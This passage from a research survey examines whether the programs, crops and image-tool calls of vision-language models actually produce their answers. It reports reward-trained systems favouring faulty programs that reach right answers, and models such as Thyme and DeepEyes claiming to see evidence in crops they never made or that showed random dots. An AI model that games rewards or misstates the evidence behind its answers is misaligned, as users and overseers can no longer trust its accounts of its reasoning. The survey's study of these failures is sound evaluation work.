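score = - sum over marked spans of log(probability given to the span)
```

Training with extra labels for some modules' outputs improved the average score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and the answers became slightly more accurate. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing worsened the score to 8.4. Without `find-max-num`, for example, the program for the longest touchdown shrinks to `find[touchdown]`, so `find` must also select the longest one.

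More faithful modules didn't reliably improve performance on unfamiliar questions. On images, the least faithful network tended to perform best on new kinds of program. But on text, labels for module outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the training questions involved maximums and the test questions involved minimums.

### Why right answers leave room for drift

Suppose a picture shows three dogs, two of them black, and the program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. The modules could reach the right answer in several ways:

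| | `find` returns | `filter` returns | `count` returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each module does its own job | Three dogs | Two black dogs | 2 |
| `find` also does the filtering | Two black dogs | The same two | 2 |
| `count` does everything | Anything | Anything | 2 |

Training on final answers compares only the program's output, 2, with the correct answer, so it rewards all three arrangements equally. Other questions may rule out some of them, but nothing in the training favours the arrangement that matches the parts' names.

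This explanation doesn't apply to the ready-made detectors in VisProg and ViperGPT, because nobody trained them on the final answers. They can still be wrong. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* (Khan, BG and colleagues, 2024) examines a program in which `find` should have returned nothing because the picture contained no squirrel, but the detector labelled a dog as one. Anyone who looks at the box the detector drew can see this ordinary mistake.

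The pressure to drift returns if someone trains ready-made modules on final answers, as Wan and colleagues did. One of their questions is whether there is either a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program puts the question to an image model separately for each object, and their method combines the probabilities:

```
P(yes) = 1 - (1 - P(laptop is plastic)) * (1 - P(chair is plastic))
```

If the right answer is yes, raising either probability raises `P(yes)`, so the model can't learn from the label which object is plastic. After training, the model's probability that the laptop was plastic had risen from 0.30 to 0.99, and the program's answer had changed from no to yes. Wan and colleagues count both changes as corrections, and they may be right about the laptop. But training on a "yes" label would have favored raising the laptop's probability even if only the chair had been plastic.

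Wan and colleagues also corrupted half of the training programs by swapping modules or their inputs. Accuracy on GQA still rose by 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 with the original programs. They reasonably present this as robustness, but it also makes higher accuracy weak evidence that the modules learned the steps the programs name. A test on a different dataset provides better evidence. Training through programs improved accuracy there by 4.1 points, compared with 1.7 for training the same image model on whole questions, so the modules had probably learned something reusable. Scoring each module against hand-drawn boxes, as Subramanian and colleagues did, would be a more direct check.

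### Passing on the whole question

A module can do exactly what its name says and still hide all the reasoning, if its job is broad enough. ViperGPT's `simple_query` sends a picture and a question to BLIP-2, a vision-language model. Surís and colleagues meant it for questions that can't be broken down any further, such as "What animal is this?", but a program can also use it like this:

```python
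def execute_command(image):
    picture = ImagePatch(image)
    return picture.simple_query("Are there more cups than plates?")
```

The code shows only that BLIP-2 answered the question, much as a program that prints a constant shows only the constant.

Subramanian and colleagues measured the effect of such a shortcut in their text networks. One module, `extract-answer`, predicts the answer directly from the passage. In networks that learned to write their own programs without examples, including it raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the module score from 6.9 to 9.5 (lower is better). The other modules do worse because they get no training on questions that the network answers with the shortcut.

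For ViperGPT, the closest evidence comes from Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*. Surís and colleagues had chosen different modules for each task. When Khandelwal and colleagues used the same full set throughout, ViperGPT's average advantage over BLIP-2 alone went from 8.7 points to slightly below zero. They then removed modules and measured how much of the full system's accuracy remained:

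| Accuracy kept | Open answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 is the only module | 95% | 122% |
| Every module except BLIP-2 | 84% | 87% |

With multiple-choice questions, the system did better with BLIP-2 alone than with all its modules. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2 does most of the heavy lifting. The 84% seems to contradict this, since the system apparently managed well without BLIP-2. They explain that other modules can take over from it, but the figure also depends on the scoring. They had a language model judge the open answers. By the datasets' own scoring, which looks for matching words, the system without BLIP-2 kept only about 44% of its accuracy on average. (They trust the language model more, because it was right in 93% of the disagreements they checked.)

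These figures show how well ViperGPT could do by delegating, not how often it delegates. Khandelwal and colleagues say that the version with only BLIP-2 "often calls BLIP-2 directly in a single step", but they don't give a rate for that version or for the full system. It would be easy to count at least the obvious cases, where a program passes the original question unchanged to one module.

Training can also encourage delegation. Khan and colleagues trained CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, to write better programs, without changing the image models. CodeLlama wrote programs for questions with known answers, and training reinforced those that returned the right answer. For "Is the weather partly cloudy or cloudless?", GPT-3.5 wrote a program that checked for each condition separately and returned "unknown". The trained CodeLlama wrote one that passed the whole question to `simple_query`,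 which correctly returned "partly cloudy".

This kind of training also rewards faulty programs that happen to give the right answer. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose at first and then fell as training reinforced bad reasoning. They stabilised the process by adding a few programs that people had corrected, and accuracy on GQA rose from 50.0% to 59.2%. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) uses a more detailed reward to discourage programs that earn credit without doing the task. The problem also occurs outside training. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *ViUniT* that 33% of the programs that produced correct answers were incorrect.

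Sometimes the delegation happens outside the program. In *PropTest* (2024), if the program's output fails a software test, a vision-language model can answer instead. A reader would then need to know that the program didn't produce the answer. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports an early version of this problem. When the parser for neural module networks couldn't handle a long question, it fell back on a generic layout, `_what _thing`, that was unrelated to the question's structure.

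Delegating is sometimes justified. *Visual Programmability* (2025) argues that translating some charts into code loses or distorts essential information, and that the code then gives a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty when looking at the chart directly would work better. Delegating may be worth it for the accuracy, but the program then explains very little.

### Programs that never receive the picture

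Studies disagree about whether the programs or the image models cause more errors. Gupta and Kembhavi found that faulty programs were the largest source of error, affecting 16% of the GQA questions they checked. In *VDebugger*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) attributed 58% of errors to program logic. But in 2025, Wan and colleagues checked 100 examples from each of three datasets, using programs written by the newer DeepSeek-V3. They found very few bad programs and traced most errors to the image models. The systems differ, so the comparison is rough, but language models have clearly become better at writing code.

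A system called Vis2State keeps the two kinds of error apart. Jin, Liu and Qian (2026), in *Vis2State*, have a vision-language model describe a puzzle as a list of facts, called the state, and write a program that receives the state but not the picture. In one puzzle, a player has to push a box to a goal in as few pushes as possible. The model wrote this state (the dots stand for the walls around the edge):

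```
{"grid_size": [6,6],
 "box": [2,3], "goal": [3,4],
 "player": [4,4],
 "walls": [..., [1,3]]}
```

Each pair gives a row and a column, counting from zero. The box has to move one cell down and one to the right, but a wall directly above it stops the player from pushing it down first. Pushing it right first doesn't help, because the box then blocks the only way to the cell above it. The program searched the legal moves and correctly returned four pushes. When the same model reasoned in prose without tools, it put the goal in the wrong place, overlooked the wall and answered two.

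A reader can compare the state with the picture without understanding the search, which makes the program easier to inspect. The comparison is also necessary. If the state had left out the wall at `[1,3]`, the same program would have returned two, which is correct for that state but wrong for the picture.

The model has five tools, which crop the picture, measure colours, show edges and outline patches of colour. The tools do only simple image processing, so the model decides whether a patch is a wall or a goal. It can revise the state or the program as often as its limits on time and calls allow, and then submits the answer itself. In a puzzle about swapping coloured tiles, it worked out the number of swaps from colour measurements without running a program.

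Jin and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

| Accuracy (%) | AlgoPuzzleVQA | VisualPuzzles | VisuLogic | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, no tools | 82.3 | 61.6 | 35.5 | 85.2 |
| Code only | 90.0 | 64.0 | 37.7 | 89.5 |
| Inspection only | 92.1 | 72.0 | 43.0 | 92.1 |
| Inspection and code | 96.9 | 73.5 | 43.1 | 91.7 |
| Vis2State | 97.8 | 75.0 | 49.1 | 93.3 |

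Inspection helped more than code on all four benchmarks, even on AlgoPuzzleVQA, whose mazes and box puzzles seem well suited to a search program. Requiring a written state added about one to six more points. Some of that gain may come from the accompanying instructions to check the state against the picture before solving. The full method also produced 1.7 to 2.8 times as much text as inspection and code without a written state.

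### Changing the state and keeping the program

To test whether the programs use the state, Jin and colleagues reran the saved programs on edited states for 200 questions from AlgoPuzzleVQA and 200 from PuzzleVQA. One edit to each state changed the correct answer to another of the options, and a control edit left it the same. They used separate reference programs to confirm the correct answers.

| Correct outputs | AlgoPuzzleVQA | PuzzleVQA |
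|---|---|---|
| Original state | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Edit that changes the answer | 196 of 200 (98.0%) | 187 of 200 (93.5%) |
| Edit that keeps the answer | 200 of 200 | 197 of 200 |

A program that returned a stored answer would have failed whenever the answer changed, so nearly all of these programs did at least some computation. In nine of the 17 failures, the program calculated the correct new value but returned the wrong option or none. The other eight gave a wrong answer or no answer.

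The programs score perfectly on the original states because Jin and colleagues chose only questions that the saved program had already solved and that a reference program could check. The AlgoPuzzleVQA questions come from seven of its 18 puzzle families. Almost a third of the questions are water jug puzzles, and none are mazes or box puzzles. The success rate could well be lower on questions where the model struggled.

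Python carried out every step of the reruns, without the model. High scores are therefore much less surprising here than in the test by Somov and colleagues, where a model had to follow an edited checklist or trace. The results don't show whether DeepSeek would have submitted the new answer after seeing the program's output. They also don't show that the original state matched the picture, because a program can follow its state perfectly even when that state has a wall in the wrong place.

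### Seeing the puzzle and finding the rule

Jin and colleagues took the 1,709 questions that DeepSeek got wrong when it reasoned in prose, sorted them by type of mistake, and counted how many Vis2State answered correctly. Misreading the picture was the most common mistake on three of the four benchmarks, where it accounted for 44% to 55% of the errors.

| Original mistake | Vis2State then answered correctly |
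|---|---|
| Search or calculation | 75.9% |
| Misreading the picture | 55.4% |
| Representing the problem or finding its rule | 50.8% |

The model therefore remains weaker at perception than at calculation, but it is at least as weak at finding the rule. Many PuzzleVQA questions require the model to infer a pattern from a few coloured or numbered shapes. It can list every shape correctly and still write a program for the wrong pattern, and Python will run that program without raising an error.

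The gap between calculation and the other two categories may be smaller than it looks. Most of the search errors seem to come from AlgoPuzzleVQA, where Vis2State corrected 92.5% of errors of all kinds. On VisuLogic, it corrected only 36.3%. The categories also describe the mistakes that DeepSeek made in prose, so when Vis2State failed on one of these questions, it may have failed for a different reason. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash classified most of its own mistakes, and GPT-6 Astra and then the researchers decided the unclear cases.

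## Do image tools return the evidence that the question needs?

Most visual programs run from start to finish and then produce an answer, but many newer vision-language models call image tools while they reason. They crop or enlarge part of a picture, look at the result, and then crop again or answer. OpenAI popularised this in 2025 with its o3 model and called it "thinking with images". The open models DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner have a cropping tool. Thyme and CodeV write short Python programs, which can also rotate an image, change its contrast or do calculations. All four build on the same small model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

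### Finding a pair of slippers

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, print a complete run. The question is what colour the slippers in a photograph are, and the options are black, red, blue and pink. The photograph is 2,251 pixels wide and 1,500 high. CodeV first writes that the slippers are small and lie near the centre of a boat, so it needs to zoom in. Then it writes some code, shortened here:

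```python
image = cv2.imread("12.jpg")
crop = image[850:950, 1100:1300]
crop = cv2.resize(crop, None, fx=2, fy=2)
cv2.imwrite("processed_1.jpg", crop)
```

Software runs the code and returns the enlarged crop to the model. The crop covers about 0.6% of the photograph. CodeV writes that the slippers are clearly visible and blue, and answers (C).

Unlike GPT-3 in VisProg, CodeV has the whole photograph when it writes its code, and it then reads the crop and states the answer itself. The code never mentions a colour, so it doesn't show why the answer is blue. The model may even have known the colour before it cropped anything. The question doesn't mention a boat, so the model had evidently taken in much of the scene already. A reader can check whether the crop shows the slippers, but this doesn't establish whether the model used the crop.

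### Right answers without the right crop

Hou and colleagues checked the crops that DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner made on V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs. They gave GPT-4o the question and one crop at a time, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. They counted a run as faithful if at least one crop did, although "relevant" would be a more accurate word. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came from runs with a relevant crop.

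Hou and colleagues suggest that the models often got the other answers right by guessing from cues such as the answer options. A simpler explanation is that the models still have the whole photograph. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepEyes on V\* with and without its cropping tool. It scored 81.8% with the tool and 83.8% without it.

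GPT-4o's instructions are, if anything, lenient. A crop of one object is enough to pass when the question is about two. A very large crop can also pass. In a run that Hou and colleagues themselves present as unfaithful, the question is where a person is standing relative to a recycling bin. CodeV wrote that its first crop had missed the bin, then took a second that covers 73% of the photograph. That crop may well contain both the person and the bin, but it barely narrows down where the model found its answer.

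Relevant crops become much rarer as images get larger. The next table adds HR-Bench, whose two versions have images roughly 4,000 and 8,000 pixels across. Each cell gives the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly, then the percentage that it answered correctly with a relevant crop.

| Correct / correct with a relevant crop (%) | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
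| DeepEyes | 84.8 / 49.7 | 73.1 / 24.7 | 69.1 / 6.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 / 34.1 | 70.1 / 20.1 | 68.5 / 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 / 7.0 | 76.8 / 1.0 | 71.2 / 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 / 68.0 | 76.1 / 33.5 | 71.3 / 13.3 |

On the largest images, where zooming in should matter most, about 90% of DeepEyes's correct answers and about 80% of CodeV's came without a relevant crop. Thyme's scores were low for a different reason. It called a tool in fewer than 10% of its runs, and it often wrote about a "cropped image" that it had never made.

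### Rewarding relevant crops

Hou and colleagues blame the way these models learn. Reinforcement learning usually rewards them for a correct answer, sometimes with a bonus for using a tool, so a useless crop earns as much as a useful one. CodeV's training method, called TAPO, adds a score for what each tool call returns:

```
reward = w_answer * (answer score) + w_tool * (average tool score)
```

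A second model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, scores CodeV's tool use. An image gets 1 if it clearly shows at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match, while obvious misuse of a tool gets a negative score. The second model receives the question and the image but not CodeV's reasoning or code, so CodeV can't raise its score by describing a bad crop persuasively. The answer still counts more than the tool scores. CodeV attempts each question eight times, and if two attempts are correct, the one with the more relevant crops gets more reinforcement.

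After learning to write image code from 333,000 of Thyme's training examples, CodeV averaged 61.7% on perception benchmarks. TAPO then raised its average to 69.7%. Rewarding only correct answers instead raised it to 67.5%, but the model increasingly reasoned in text without tools. Crop relevance was compared across models. CodeV answered correctly with a relevant crop on 68.0% of V\* questions, versus 49.7% for DeepEyes and 7.0% for Thyme.

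That is a large improvement, but the reward and the test ask nearly the same thing about each crop, so training on one was bound to help with the other. Neither checks whether the answer follows from the crop. (The rewards for agreement between a graph and the stated answer, which Senatorov and colleagues used, at least compare the two.)

### Checking each image during the run

CodeV's judge works only during training. In *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the model judges its own images while it is answering. Each time a tool returns an image, the same model receives the question and the image under a separate prompt, decides whether the image helps, and gives a short reason. If the model decides that the image helps, software adds the image and the verdict to the model's working. Otherwise, the software deletes the image and adds only the verdict.

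Suppose the slippers crop had shown only the deck. The software would delete the crop and leave a note that the slippers were missing, and the model could then crop somewhere else or go back to the full photograph. The deleted crop could affect the answer only through that note, because the model would no longer have the image when it answered. That limit does not apply to images that the software keeps.

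Training also rewards the share of tool calls that work and help:

```
tool reward = 1 - (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls
```

A run with one good crop and one bad crop earns a reward of 0.5, whether or not its answer is right. When Wang and colleagues gave this reward only for correct answers, the model ended up hardly using tools.

They tested the two uses of the verdict separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with at least one image that a much larger model judged helpful, counting only runs that produced tool images. The software kept the unhelpful images for this test.

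| Correct runs with a helpful image (%) | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7 | 76.2 | 53.1 |
| Model doesn't receive the verdicts | 78.8 | 57.0 | 15.7 |
| Reward ignores the verdicts | 75.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 |
| Neither | 72.2 | 33.5 | 4.6 |

On the largest images, the full method raised the share of good crops from 4.6% to 53.1%. Yet average accuracy over the three benchmarks rose only from 76.1% to 79.4%. If the model had needed good crops for most of its answers, this improvement should have raised accuracy much more.

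Deleting unhelpful images also makes a run look better than it was. For a version built on the newer Qwen3-VL 8B, the share on HR-Bench 8K was 70.8% with every image kept and 91.2% with the unhelpful ones deleted. Anyone inspecting a run therefore needs to see the deleted images too.

The reasons FaithEyes gives for its verdicts also deserve some suspicion. To make the first training examples, Wang and colleagues took runs with one or two tool calls and labelled the last call helpful and any earlier one unhelpful. They then gave a larger model these verdicts to justify and instructed it not to mention that it had been given them. FaithEyes thus learned to give reasons from text that the larger model wrote to fit verdicts already decided. Its reasons may describe the images accurately and still not be why it reached its verdicts.

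### Could the crops answer the question by themselves?

A crop can show the right object without containing enough evidence to answer the question. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used two stricter measures. Crops are relevant if they support everything claimed in the model's answer, and sufficient if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crops and their positions alone. GPT-4o's judgements on V\* agreed with human annotators' about 90% of the time.

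DeepEyes's crops were relevant in 75.7% of its V\* runs about an object's attributes, such as its colour, but in only 10.4% of those about how two objects are arranged. This makes sense, because a close-up of a mailbox can't show which side of a woman it is on. (Absolute figures depend heavily on the judge and the definition. On HR-Bench 8K, Liu and colleagues rated 24.4% of DeepEyes's runs relevant, far more than Hou and colleagues' figures imply, although their definition is stricter.)

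They also changed the text and the images of a run separately and had the model answer again. For the text, they had GPT-4o insert a mistake that favoured a wrong option, such as changing "blue" to "red". For the images, they replaced each crop with a different region that barely overlapped it, and left the text unchanged. The last row of the table is for a model they trained themselves.

| V\* | Relevant (%) | Sufficient (%) | Accuracy change, text altered | Accuracy change, crops replaced |
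|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 50.0 | 59.4 | −13.1 | −1.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 26.2 | 41.0 | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 61.3 | 75.9 | −17.8 | −3.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence, but the comparison seems to favour that conclusion. The altered text names a wrong answer, which a model could copy, as Garcia's models copied the last line of a solution. Replacing a crop leaves in place whatever the model wrote after receiving the original. If the model had already written that the slippers were blue, a replacement crop showing the deck might not change its answer, even if it had learned the colour from the original crop. The test therefore shows that crops have little direct effect once the text is written, but it can't rule out that they shaped the text.

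Their remedy rewards crops that are sufficient and small:

```
reward = correctness + format + 0.5 * sufficiency * compactness
```

Sufficiency is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Compactness is the average amount of image data over several attempts at the question, divided by the amount in this attempt. The extra reward is 0.5 × sufficiency × compactness, so sufficient crops at half the average size earn 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 point, and insufficient crops earn nothing extra, however small they are. Without the compactness term, the model learned to take very large crops, sometimes of the entire picture, which are sufficient but don't show a reader which part of the picture matters.

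Liu and colleagues built on Pixel-Reasoner's training, so Pixel-Reasoner is the fairest baseline for their model. On V\*, the share of runs with relevant crops more than doubled, and sufficiency rose by 35 points. The gains on HR-Bench 8K were smaller, from 21.9% to 29.3% for relevance and from 34.0% to 44.7% for sufficiency. Replacing the new model's crops lowered its accuracy on V\* by 3.7 points, a net loss of seven questions out of 191. The crops became much better evidence for a reader, but their measured effect on the answers grew only a little. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent link between better crops and higher accuracy.

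### When a relevant crop goes unused

A crop can contain the slippers without the model using it. Zhao and colleagues replaced the first crop in each V\* run, either with one centred on the right object or with a random one that didn't contain it, and checked what the model wrote next. DeepEyes wrote that the object was visible in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it. CodeV, which had the most relevant crops in Hou and colleagues' comparison, wrote that the object was missing from 87.9% of the crops that showed it and from 84.1% of its own first crops.

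CodeV may have learned this behavior from its training examples, some of which contain a bad crop followed by a better one. Its run with the recycling bin follows that pattern. Wang and colleagues drew on the same collection but didn't train FaithEyes on the bad crops, so that it wouldn't learn to make a bad crop and then correct it.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a correct crop doesn't prove that the model used it. When they masked, scrambled, swapped or removed all the images returned to CodeV, its reasoning text changed in 79% to 90% of runs, but its answer changed in only 8% to 10%. They take this as a sign that CodeV relies on its tools. That is fair for the reasoning text, but the answers mostly stayed the same, often because the model reached them another way.

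A crop can also be relevant but unnecessary. In *R²*, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-VL 8B attempt questions repeatedly with and without tools. It reliably solved between 61% and 68% of the questions in V\* and the two versions of HR-Bench either way. Tools clearly helped with at most 12.44% of the questions in any of the seven benchmarks tested. For most V\* questions, even a perfect crop of the right object would therefore be weak evidence that the answer came from the crop.

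A model can also use a crop that is irrelevant to the question. If CodeV had cropped a pair of red shoes by mistake and answered "red", the crop would have determined the answer without showing the slippers. A crop of an empty deck might usefully lead the model to search elsewhere. Hou and colleagues' main measure would exclude the red-shoes case because it covers only correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues think that models learn to ignore crops because so many training questions don't require zooming. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while how often it claimed to see the object in crops that lacked it rose from 51.7% to 100%. They therefore trained a new model, FaithTwI, on questions that it answered better when given the correct crop, and rechecked which questions qualified as training went on. They didn't reward the model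 for where it cropped.

FaithTwI correctly recognised whether the object was there in 94.5% of the replaced crops, compared with 55.2% for CodeV and 50.0% for DeepEyes. Tools also helped it more, raising its accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 71.5% to 77.3%. But most of the improvement in recognition seems to come from a simpler step before the main training, in which FaithTwI was trained on 1,000 examples, some of them showing a model recognising that a crop had missed. It scored 51.9% on recognition without those examples, and 91.9% with them but without the selected questions and a related reward for answering directly when possible.

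Even FaithTwI's recognition score covers only what the model writes immediately after a crop. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) and similar audits investigate whether the final answer depends on the crop by replacing what the tools return.

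## Does the answer depend on what the image tools return?

When Jin and colleagues edited the facts given to Vis2State's programs, the output changed accordingly because Python computed it from those facts. With image tools, the model reads the crop and states the answer itself, so changing the crop might not change the answer. Even a relevance rate as high as CodeV's therefore doesn't show that the crops affected the answers.

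Several groups tested this in 2026 by changing or withholding what the tools return. In one run in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, published in August, the model DeepEyes had to say whether a glove was rubber, cotton, kevlar or leather. It guessed rubber from the photograph and zoomed in to confirm, but the researchers replaced the crop with random coloured dots. DeepEyes then wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material that matches the appearance of rubber", and answered rubber. Anyone who read only the text would think the crop had confirmed the guess.

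An answer like this could have come from the photograph, which the model has throughout, or from something new in the crop. Writing the tool call might also affect the answer. A model that has written that it will zoom in on a glove that looks like rubber may become more confident that the glove is rubber, whatever the tool returns. The researchers used three interventions to separate these possibilities.

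### Removing the tools, then replacing every crop

They first had six open models answer questions from five benchmarks with and without tools. Then they restored the tools but replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the same photograph. The table shows the results on V\* and the average number of tool calls per question.

| V\* | Accuracy, no tools (%) | Accuracy, tools (%) | Accuracy, random crops (%) | Calls, tools | Calls, random crops |
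|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |

DeepEyes scored about the same in all three conditions, so its crops made no measurable difference to its accuracy.

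Thyme, the only one of the six models that writes code to handle images, was 2.6 to 6.3 points more accurate with tools on the five benchmarks, but replacing its crops with random ones changed its accuracy by only about one point or less. Thyme rarely calls a tool, so there were few crops to replace, and the crops are very unlikely to explain the gain. The prompt is a more likely cause, because the researchers turned the tools off by replacing each model's usual prompt with a short request to reason step by step. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, used a different prompt that forbade code, and Thyme then did slightly better on V\* without tools (83.8%) than with them (82.7%).

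### Why three models collapsed

The large drops for Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models are hard to interpret, although they look like the opposite of DeepEyes's result. These models often detected that a crop was wrong. When Mini-o3 received a random crop instead of the glove, it wrote that the crop had missed and tried another part of the photograph. Each model could make at most twelve calls, and a run that used them all without giving an answer counted as wrong. With random crops, 84.8% of Mini-o3's runs reached the limit.

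The researchers repeated the test on V\*, this time telling any model that reached the limit to answer at once. Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, so about 70% of its original drop came from runs that ended without an answer. Qwen3-VL 4B recovered to 69.6%, but Mini-o3 reached only 36.6%.

The researchers' explanation for the remaining drop, that the models had lost useful evidence, is incomplete. Mini-o3 scored 82.3% with no tools, so if random crops had only deprived it of evidence, its accuracy should have fallen only to about that level. The wrong crops, or the long series of failed attempts, must have made it worse at answering from the photograph. These drops show that what the tools return can affect the answers, but they don't measure how much the real crops had helped.

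The score also depends on which image replaces the tool's output. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 61.8% when the replacements were black images instead of random crops. In the glove run, it produced an apology for a technical problem and went back to the original photograph. A random crop looks like a normal result, so the model is less likely to treat it as a fault.

### Replacing one crop

The third intervention avoids long failed runs by changing a single crop and measuring the effect immediately. The researchers stop the run, add the marker that opens an answer, and read the probability the model gives to each option. The margin is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. They measure it before the call, after the real crop and after a random crop, with the same earlier text and the same call each time. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the difference between the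 two changes:

```
change_real   = margin after real crop   - margin before call
change_random = margin after random crop - margin before call
VEG           = change_real - change_random
```

Suppose the margin is 0.30 before the call, 0.80 after the real crop and 0.45 after a random one. The real crop raised it by 0.50 and the random crop by 0.15, so VEG is 0.35. The margin before the call cancels out, and 0.80 minus 0.45 gives the same result. It is still worth measuring, because it shows that 0.15 of the improvement would have happened even with a useless crop. (In the experiment, each VEG is an average over three random crops.)

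On V\*, DeepEyes's margin rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, which leaves a VEG of 0.05. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on what the crop showed. Writing out the call may have made the model more confident. The margin before the call may also be artificially low, because the researchers forced an answer just as the model was about to use a tool.

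Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, suspect that most of the benefit of a tool call comes from its text, which already describes what to look for and where. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B with real crops and another that received only a note saying the image had been skipped. After training on 65,000 examples, the version without crops scored 1.4 points higher on average over six benchmarks. So the crops weren't needed, but this is weak evidence that the calls themselves helped. On V\*, the original model scored 80.6% when answering directly, higher than the two trained versions (78.0% and 78.5%).

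Qwen3-VL 8B had an average VEG of 0.20. The model often zooms in when it already has the answer. In 64% of its calls, the margin was already above 0.95, so a crop could hardly improve it. In the other calls, VEG averaged 0.55, so a crop can make a large difference when the model is unsure.

### How often did the models use tools effectively?

The researchers then sorted the V\* runs into four groups. A run counts as effective if it stayed within the call limit, the model was unsure before its first call, at least one crop had a VEG of 0.01 or more, and the model stopped calling tools once its margin passed 0.95.

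| V\* runs (%) | No tool call | Already sure, or no helpful crop | Helpful crop, but too many calls | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 |

DeepEyes's 7.9% is only 15 runs out of 191. On HR-Bench 4K its share was 4.9%, and Mini-o3's was 42.8%.

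A reader can sometimes spot a needless call without running an experiment. The model had written its final answer before making the call in about 58% of the runs where it was already sure or no crop helped, compared with about 28% of the effective runs.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* concludes that a minority of runs produces most of the accuracy gained from tools. For Qwen3-VL 8B, tools raised V\* accuracy by 6.9 points, and the runs classed as effective account for the whole gain. This result follows partly from the definition of an effective run, which requires a positive VEG. VEG measures movement towards the correct answer, so selecting runs this way favours those that ended correctly.

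The definition also misclassifies runs in which a crop misled the model. A crop that pushes the model towards a wrong answer has a negative VEG, so if no other crop helps, the run is counted as one in which the crops had no effect. In the runs that Qwen3-VL 8B got wrong, even the most helpful crop had an average VEG of −0.43. There were only about 17 of these runs, but the crops probably did influence their answers. The percentages in the last column therefore show how often crops helped, and a model may depend on its crops more often than that.

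### Pictures that hurt when false but don't help when true

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separates whether an intermediate picture helps the model from whether the model's answer depends on it. A single accuracy score mixes the two. The study gave four models 1,200 problems, after removing those that a model could usually solve from a written description of the image.

Each model worked under four conditions. It reasoned in prose alone, or it planned edits to the image, such as highlighting an object or drawing a line, that nobody carried out. In the third condition, an image editor made each edit and returned the new picture. In the fourth, the editor secretly changed something important to the problem while keeping the picture natural-looking. The effect was clearest on 200 questions about computer-generated 3D scenes:

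| Accuracy on 3D scenes (%) | Prose only | Edits planned but not made | Edited picture | False picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 60.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 40.0 |

The models' average accuracy was no higher with edited pictures (63.6%) than when they only planned the edits (64.9%). But false pictures cut it to 50.0%, so the models evidently relied on the pictures. In one case, o3 counted five objects instead of two after the editor put the markers in the wrong places.

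The edited pictures didn't help, partly because the editor made mistakes in many of them. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, scored the requested edits 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1 for relevance, but scored how accurately the editor carried them out at only 0.59 to 0.63. Accurate edits hardly helped either. On the 3D questions where the judge gave the edit full marks, answer accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than without the edit.

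Across all 1,200 problems, the false pictures lowered accuracy by only 0.9 to 4.4 points, although answers differed in 32.7% to 54.2% of cases. Some answers would change between any two runs of the same model, so these rates probably overstate the pictures' effect. On the other hand, the false pictures were often poorly made. People checked 120 of them, and only 68 met all five of the researchers' criteria. For those 68, accuracy fell by 8.8 points, a net loss of six questions.

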